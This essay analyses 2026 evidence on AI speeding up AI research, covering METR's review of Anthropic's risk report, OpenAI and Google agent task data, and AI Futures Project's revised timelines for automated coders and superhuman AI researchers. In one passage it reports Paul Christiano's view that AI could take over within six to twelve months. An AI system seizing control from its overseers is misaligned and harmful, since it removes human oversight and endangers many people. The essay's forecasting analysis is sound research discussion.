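METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR and wrote the 2020 forecast that Davidson extended, went further. After she read the November report and Anthropic's policy, it looked to her as though the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

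In September, between the August report and METR's assessment, Anthropic said it had found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. It estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in that month's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to thezvi. METR's conclusion differs from Anthropic's less than it appears to. METR's doubling counts all causes, and it attributes a speedup of 1.8 to AI. METR also had data on models that Anthropic finished training in September and October, while Anthropic's statement concerned a speedup that had lasted for some time. If AI also accounted for 80% of the increase in pace behind the Haiku card's figure of 1.7, the speedup from AI would be 1.56, close to the Opus 5.5 estimate.

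A different baseline could reverse this answer. If AI was already making Anthropic's overall progress 11% faster before October 2025, progress would now be twice as fast as with no AI at all (1.8 × 1.11 ≈ 2). Whether AI has doubled Anthropic's pace therefore depends on a small effect from 2024 and 2025 that nobody measured well.

Other companies use different thresholds. In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI said one sign of "critical" self-improvement would be a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. For the imaginary laboratory, that would mean 20 doublings of effective compute a year instead of four. Computing power would still contribute two, so software would have to contribute 18 instead of two, for a research speedup of 9, far above METR's range. A statement that a company has or has not crossed its self-improvement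 threshold is useful to a forecaster only if it also gives the threshold as a number.

### Short tasks at OpenAI and Google

Ramez Naam argues that benchmark trends, including Anthropic's, exaggerate how well AI does real research. In September 2026 OpenAI published its agents' monthly success rates, from January to July, on internal research tasks of different lengths. Naam read the results as flat. In November OpenAI released a longer, more detailed series that used a revised method. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for one period with its Gemini 4 Argon model.

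Naam used these figures to estimate the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time, and got about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is higher than the one the company reported because he adjusted for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Estimates based on capability scores and METR's time horizons are roughly nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long) and six hours for Google (41 times as long).

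Part of that gap comes from how METR measures task length. Naam notes that an expert in the task's field might be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses. A tenfold difference would reduce the gap at OpenAI from 33-fold to about threefold. But it would not explain slower growth, because dividing every value by ten leaves the growth rate unchanged.

The more serious part of Naam's objection is about growth. He reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than either AI 2027 or METR's trend would predict. Among models that METR has tested, about five points on the Epoch index correspond to one doubling of that horizon. If the same is true of Anthropic's index, a rise of 29 points a year would mean that the horizon nearly quadrupled in those four months. Faster progress on benchmarks would do much less to speed up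 the next round of research if it didn't carry over to research tasks.

But success rates at a fixed task length can stay flat while agents improve, because researchers choose which tasks to give them. As researchers learn that agents can handle routine half-hour tasks, they may start assigning less clearly described ones that take the same time, so the success rate reflects a harder mix. METR's follow-up trial had a related problem because developers held back the tasks on which AI would have helped most. OpenAI would have to give successive models the same real research tasks to show whether the agents themselves had stopped improving.

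An agent with a short horizon can also provide a useful speedup. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a task that would take 16 minutes by hand, spends two minutes describing it and two checking the result, and has to redo it by hand one time in five. The task then takes an average of 4 + 0.2 × 16, or 7.2 minutes of the researcher's time, which makes the work 2.2 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if failures were hard to spot, and larger if the researcher ran several agents at once.

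OpenAI's researchers were using more AI. dprkay estimates from a graph the company published that daily spending on AI by a researcher at the 90th percentile doubled between 10 July and 15 August, to about $7,500. The cost to OpenAI may be much lower if that figure is based on the price customers pay, but dprkay thinks that even at a tenth of the price, spending could double only a few more times before it became unaffordable. Rising use shows that researchers find the agents worth running, but not that research is speeding up in proportion. OpenAI's task records don't measure that speedup either, because they track what agents finish, not how fast the company's models improve.

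Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI and Google, and METR's from Anthropic, so both could be right about the companies they describe. Naam criticises Anthropic for not releasing comparable data on real tasks. Without such data, outsiders can't tell whether the steeper slope on Anthropic's benchmarks also appears in its researchers' daily work.

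## How did new speedup estimates bring forecasts forward in 2026?

AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward in April, August and November 2026. The April change came mainly from faster growth in time horizons, and the speedup hardly mattered. In August the group began to prefer coding uplift as the basis for forecasting the Automated Coder, but the dates moved by only a few months. The large change came on 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, and his colleagues also expected that milestone in 2027.

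### April: faster time horizons

Between December and April, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved by a similar amount, to mid-2030. AI Futures Project attributed the change mainly to a new version of METR's time-horizon data, in which horizons grew faster, and to METR's measurements of new models such as Claude Opus 4.6, which kept up the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the 80%-success horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

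In a simplified calculation, the faster trend mattered more than the lower requirement. If AI starts with a horizon of one hour and the doubling time stays constant, reaching three working years, or about 6,000 hours, takes 12.6 doublings. That is 69 months at the old doubling time and 50 at Kokotajlo's new one. Lowering the requirement to one year reduces the wait to 44 months. The actual shift was about a year and a half rather than 25 months, partly because each doubling is easier than the last in the full model. Lifland's forecast moved about as far as Kokotajlo's, although the update mentions a lower requirement only for Kokotajlo.

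None of this was new evidence about how much AI helps researchers. The forecasters updated their figure for current coding uplift only because time had passed, and they considered this a minor change. They also noted that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. That revenue suggests that programmers find the agent useful, but it doesn't measure how much faster they work.

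### August: extrapolating coding uplift

In August, Lifland and colleagues added coding uplift as an alternative to time horizons. They thought it was easier to estimate the uplift at which AI could replace a company's programmers than the time horizon at which it could do so.

Their simplest version assumes that the gain from AI, which is the coding uplift minus 1, doubles at regular intervals. If *u* is today's uplift, *U* the uplift at the Automated Coder and *d* the doubling time, the wait is:

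$$t=d\times\log_2\left(\frac{U-1}{u-1}\right)$$

An uplift of 1 means no help from AI, so only the part above 1 doubles, as in the formula Lifland had intended for AI 2027.

Kokotajlo's median estimate of current uplift was 2. He treated 1.04, the lower of the two results from METR's follow-up trial, as roughly a lower bound. The average of 4 from Anthropic's staff survey was at the high end. Greenblatt had also privately given him an estimate of 1.7 for research labour as a whole, and the figure for coding alone should be higher.

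Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months. The multiplier reported in Anthropic's surveys had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 had grown twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. That is about 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. But Claude Mythos Preview was well above the long-term trend in capabilities, so the forecasters treated it as if it had come out later, when the trend would have reached its level. This lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo went higher partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower.

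He chose 20 for the uplift at the Automated Coder. The full AI Futures Model gives 32 in its median case, but it leaves out the possibility that companies will use AI for coding tasks that people do more efficiently.

With these values, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counted from August 2026, that puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in May 2028.

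### How much the date depends on today's uplift

The table gives the wait in months for other values of today's uplift and the doubling time, holding the uplift at the Automated Coder at 20.

| Coding uplift today | Gain doubles every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 31 | 44 | 62 |
| 1.2 | 23 | 33 | 46 |
| 2 | 15 | 21 | 30 |
| 4 | 9 | 13 | 19 |

If the gain from AI doubles every five months, METR's low speedup figure of 1.04 puts the Automated Coder in the spring of 2030, and Anthropic's survey average of 4 puts it in September 2027. The present gains, 0.04 and 3, differ by a factor of 75, but the dates are only about two and a half years apart because each halving of today's gain delays the forecast by one doubling time.

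A 40% longer doubling time makes the whole wait 40% longer. The uplift required for the Automated Coder has the smallest effect within the forecasters' own range. Raising it from 20 to 32 adds three and a half months.

The formula is most sensitive when the gain is close to zero. Choosing between the two results of METR's follow-up, 1.04 and about 1.2, moves the date by almost a year. At an uplift of exactly 1, the formula predicts that the Automated Coder never arrives. The 2025 trial found a slowdown, so it gives no date, because doubling a negative gain never produces 19. A forecaster who uses this method therefore learns very little about the date from studies that find little or no uplift.

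Kokotajlo used the survey for the trend but rejected its level, estimating a speedup of 2 in August when staff had reported 4 in April. These positions are consistent if staff always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, because the factor then cancels out of the growth rate. AI Futures Project acknowledged that the trend would be wrong if the exaggeration had grown. For example, if the first survey was accurate and the second overstated the gain threefold, the true gain would have gone from 0.25 to 1, which is two doublings instead of 3.6. With the correction for Mythos Preview, the doubling time would then be 6.3 months, and the Automated Coder would arrive in the autumn of 2028 instead of the spring.

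The two surveys also report different kinds of average. Using the geometric mean for both would raise the first figure to 1.35 and the corrected doubling time from 3.5 months to about four months. Both problems make growth look faster than it was, and Kokotajlo's choice of five months allows for some of that error.

### Three methods and their weights

The full model uses uplift in a more complicated way. The model calculates how productive people and AI are at coding together from three inputs: today's uplift, how the difficulty of coding tasks varies, and the level of capability at which AI can do all of those tasks. The time-horizon method sets that capability level from the horizon trend, while the uplift method derives it from the current doubling time of the gain.

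In the full model, the doubling time changes. The gain grows roughly exponentially at first, then faster as AI approaches the point where it can do every coding task. The pace also changes with growth in computing power and staff, and with AI's help with research.

The third method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the forecasters extended this relationship to the revenue they thought a company would have when it reached the Automated Coder. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but they expected growth to slow soon and used a current rate of five- to sevenfold a year.

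Each forecaster combined the results of the three methods, giving uplift the most weight. AI Futures Project preferred uplift because its value at the Automated Coder milestone is easier to estimate than the corresponding time horizon or revenue, and because its growth seems closer to a steady exponential than that of time horizons. Time horizons are easier to measure, however, and they reflect coding ability more directly than revenue does.

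With Kokotajlo's settings, the three methods gave almost the same date. He found this striking because he had guessed the inputs without calculating the results, and the agreement made him slightly more confident. It is weaker support than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because the same person chose the inputs for all three methods and each method uses the same projection of effective compute. The forecasters acknowledged that they might have favoured values that confirmed their views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own uplift values.

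They also had very different dates despite sharing the same evidence.

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median for the Automated Coder | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median was about seven months earlier than in April, and Lifland's was about five months earlier. Lifland again put his own date later than his model's, for the same reasons as in December. Brendan Halstead, publishing his first forecast with the group, thought the uplift trend could slow if AI remained hard to trust even as its technical skill improved.

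One correction in August made the forecasts later. The model had assumed that people were achieving the current pace of progress alone, which was becoming less true as AI began to help. Suppose the time horizon of the imaginary laboratory from earlier sections doubles three times a year. Its effective compute doubles five times a year with AI's help, and would double four times without it. Before the correction, the model would match the three horizon doublings to four doublings of effective compute. It would then run forward at five a year, counting AI's present help twice, and forecast 3.75 horizon doublings a year, which is 25% too many.

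### Checking AI 2027 against reality

Kokotajlo also used AI 2027 itself to make forecasts. If reality follows the scenario at some fraction of its speed, a forecaster can stretch the scenario's remaining dates to match. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first estimated this fraction in February, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and found that measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data, they raised the estimate to about 75% in July, and the August update gave a range of 70% to 90%.

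The figure depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo average the predictions. In February, averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They thought the second method was worse. By August they had dropped some older predictions and begun to grade internal and public AI systems separately on the research speedup, so the rise from 65% partly reflects changes in method.

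By the forecasters' earlier estimate, the research speedup was only 17% of what the AI 2027 scenario had predicted by that point. This was partly because they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research when the scenario began. They said their biggest error was in predicting public attention to AI, which had not increased in the survey they used to track it. The leading companies' revenue, by contrast, later rose above what the scenario had predicted.

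An average across such different quantities is a poor guide to the scenario's later dates. Benchmark scores, revenue and data centres can stay close to schedule for a while even if AI does little to speed up research. In AI 2027, progress becomes fast in 2027 because research goes five times as fast, then 25 times. A forecaster who uses the average to stretch the scenario's whole timeline assumes that the research speedup will catch up to that average.

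At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. Kokotajlo gave this method little weight and moved his median one month earlier because of it.

### November: filtering the model

According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's central conclusion was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI had sped up overall progress 1.7-fold, which they calculated put AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Three months earlier, the same forecasters had judged that the research speedup was well behind the scenario. Either the speedup rose very quickly over the summer, the August estimates were too low, or METR's central estimate is too high.

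Such a result was unlikely under the August model. Even in Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of the three, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up overall progress at least 1.7-fold by November.

The forecasters kept that model and filtered its results. Each simulation draws a value for every uncertain input, then calculates the path of AI progress, including how much AI is speeding it up in November 2026. They discarded the simulations that didn't match the speedup of 1.7. In the remaining simulations, the median arrival date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027.

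The date is so early partly because, in the median case among the remaining simulations, AI already matched a median researcher in research taste in September 2026, so it had little left to learn. Research also keeps accelerating as AI takes over more of it. The dates moved later when the forecasters also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026. Going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months means the gain above 1 doubled about every 3.3 months, and growth is usually even faster in simulations that match only the November figure.

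There is some evidence for such good research taste. In August, Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" in research taste on tasks with easily verified results. But Greenblatt had judged that AI's research taste was still weak and improving more slowly than its other skills. If he is right, the filtered simulations get the right speedup only by overestimating AI's research taste, and their dates are too early.

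Filtering also treats 1.7 as a fact, although METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3 or 3. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 4% to a world in which AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold, and 96% to one in which its effect is much smaller. If METR would be five times as likely to reach its conclusion in the first world, the probability of that world rises only to 17%. Reaching 50% would require METR's conclusion to be 24 times as likely there. Forecasters who never fully trusted their model's 4%, or who have other evidence of a large speedup, can reasonably end up much higher. But the February 2027 date assumes a speedup of 1.7, and forecasters have to allow for the chance that this is wrong when they set their own dates.

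The November update also used several simpler methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered to a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste continues | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much speedup each capability point adds | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in staff's own reports of labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
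| Davidson's toy model | Sometime in 2027 |

Three of these methods, based on trends in research taste, automated research and self-reported uplift, leave out any further speedup from automation. They still give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, because AI is already improving faster than its long-run trend. METR's finding therefore raises the estimate of the current pace of AI progress and makes a much larger speedup later seem more likely.

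A faster current pace can't fully explain Lifland's change. Suppose he had forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher for mid-2030, 43 months away. At a constant 1.7 times the expected pace, the same progress would take 25 months, until the end of 2028. To forecast 2027, he also had to expect further acceleration or conclude that AI was closer to the milestone than he had thought.

The third method in the table gives an earlier date if AI helped less in the past, because the help has then grown faster. It gives December 2027 if staff reports of past uplift are accurate, and July if AI gave no meaningful help until a year ago. In the August formula, by contrast, a lower present uplift always means a later date.

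Davidson's toy model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if a software-only singularity occurs, meaning that software progress keeps accelerating without more chips. Whether it can is a main point of dispute, so this result adds little independent support. The forecasters also tried to explain why their August model had missed such a large speedup, but reached no firm conclusion.

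### How large a labour uplift would METR's finding require?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from METR's result to what it implied about researchers. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only its public version.

If AI has doubled overall progress while computing power grows as before, she reasoned, algorithms must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the total speedup and AI's share of it. If labour and experiment compute are equally important, the labour uplift must be the square of the algorithmic speedup, or 4 to 9.

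Cotra then accounted for diminishing returns. Faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner, while Anthropic's human workforce grows at about its old rate, so AI has to provide a growing uplift to maintain the new pace. She estimated that after several months the necessary uplift would be about 10, though she thought it could be substantially more or less. She noted that Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about 12.

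An uplift of 10 would be far above what the August forecasts had assumed. Kokotajlo's values, a coding uplift of 2 in August with the gain doubling every five months, give only 2.5 in November. If the current coding uplift is set to 10 instead, the gain has little more than one doubling to go, and the Automated Coder would arrive in April 2027. The real coding uplift should be higher than the uplift across all research work, so the date would be earlier still.

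Cotra said that if the acceleration keeps compounding, the simplest extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That result is subject to every uncertainty in METR's estimate and also assumes that no new bottleneck appears. Cotra also wanted far more concrete evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

Cotra also had evidence from Anthropic's filing for its share offering, in which the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress.

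### Who moved and who didn't

Zvi Mowshowitz thought AI Futures Project had moved its forecast in the right direction but too far. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". If nobody slowed AI development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because forecasters who put the chance at 45% and 55% have medians just on either side of New Year's Day 2028, and nothing that happens in 2027 could show which was better calibrated.

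He had changed his own forecast only slightly after METR's assessment, because the AI companies had already been describing a similar acceleration. In an earlier post, thezvi contrasted this with Greenblatt, who had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year, and with METR's team, who had not expected a substantial acceleration. The same evidence can therefore move one person's forecast by three years and another's hardly at all, depending on how much weight each had already given the companies' statements.

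Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, gave a more alarming warning in a personal capacity. According to thezvi's summary, Christiano thinks AI is on course for very rapid progress and could take over within six to 12 months, and he wants companies to pause. He told an audience that there was a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government, according to Mother Jones. Someone can hold that view and still think a disaster probably won't happen that soon, so his statement can't be compared directly with Lifland's median date of 2027.

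Mother Jones describes Christiano's timing as an outlier, reporting that even among the people who worry most about AI, most think such extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months. It also notes that this circle is small. Cotra and Christiano are married, and Cotra thanked Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her essay. Several of these reactions draw on the same redacted assessment and on conversations among the same people, so they are weaker evidence than independent forecasts would be.

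Naam was among those who did not change their forecasts. He argued that influential forecasts have AI completing tasks by 2027 that would take people years, and that the gap between such forecasts and real research work at OpenAI and Google grows every month.

OpenAI's November data support Naam less clearly than that suggests. Between March and October, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. The slow growth Naam describes is at a success rate of 80%, so his conclusion depends on how reliable an agent has to be before researchers can use it.

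Two survey questions in the same publication are more useful to the sceptics. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If a team with agents and 60% of its people is as productive as a full team without agents, the agents multiply its labour by about 1.7. If labour and compute are equally important, this implies a research speedup of 1.3. The answer about compute implies 1.2.

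Those speedups are about half of what METR's central estimate implies for Anthropic, and a labour uplift of 1.7 is far below Cotra's 10. The researchers were answering a hypothetical question and might have assumed they could still use older agents, which would make the estimates too low. But someone whose work had become ten times as fast would presumably give up much more than 40% of the team to keep that speed. Either AI is helping Anthropic much more than OpenAI, or at least one of these figures is badly wrong.

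### The forecasters changed the question

The three updates don't all forecast the same event, and they don't make the same assumption about whether anyone slows AI down.

| Update | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Unclear |
| August | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | Development goes as fast as is technically feasible |
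| November | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

In August, Kokotajlo gave the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, which put his median at about the end of 2028. By November, his median for that milestone had moved into 2027. Comparing only the dates in his August and November forecasts makes the change look smaller, because the Superhuman AI Researcher is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder.

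Lifland and colleagues define the milestone as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without any AI. A company could reach that point and still benefit from keeping some human researchers.

In August, AI Futures Project decided that its forecasts would assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its documentation had implied that the forecasts allowed for political or other non-technical slowdowns, but the forecasters had not thought much about this, and some were assuming the opposite. A forecaster who had previously allowed for a slowdown would have to give an earlier date after this change, even without new evidence about AI.

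Assuming that nobody slows development down can change a forecast a lot when the date is close. Suppose a forecaster gives the Superhuman AI Researcher a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 under that assumption, but also sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would push it past that date. The overall chance is then 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, which makes the milestone less likely than not. Mowshowitz didn't attach this condition to his own figure for 2027, so part of his disagreement with AI Futures Project may come from the chance that companies or governments intervene. The November update calls for an industry-wide pause, which would make its own condition false.
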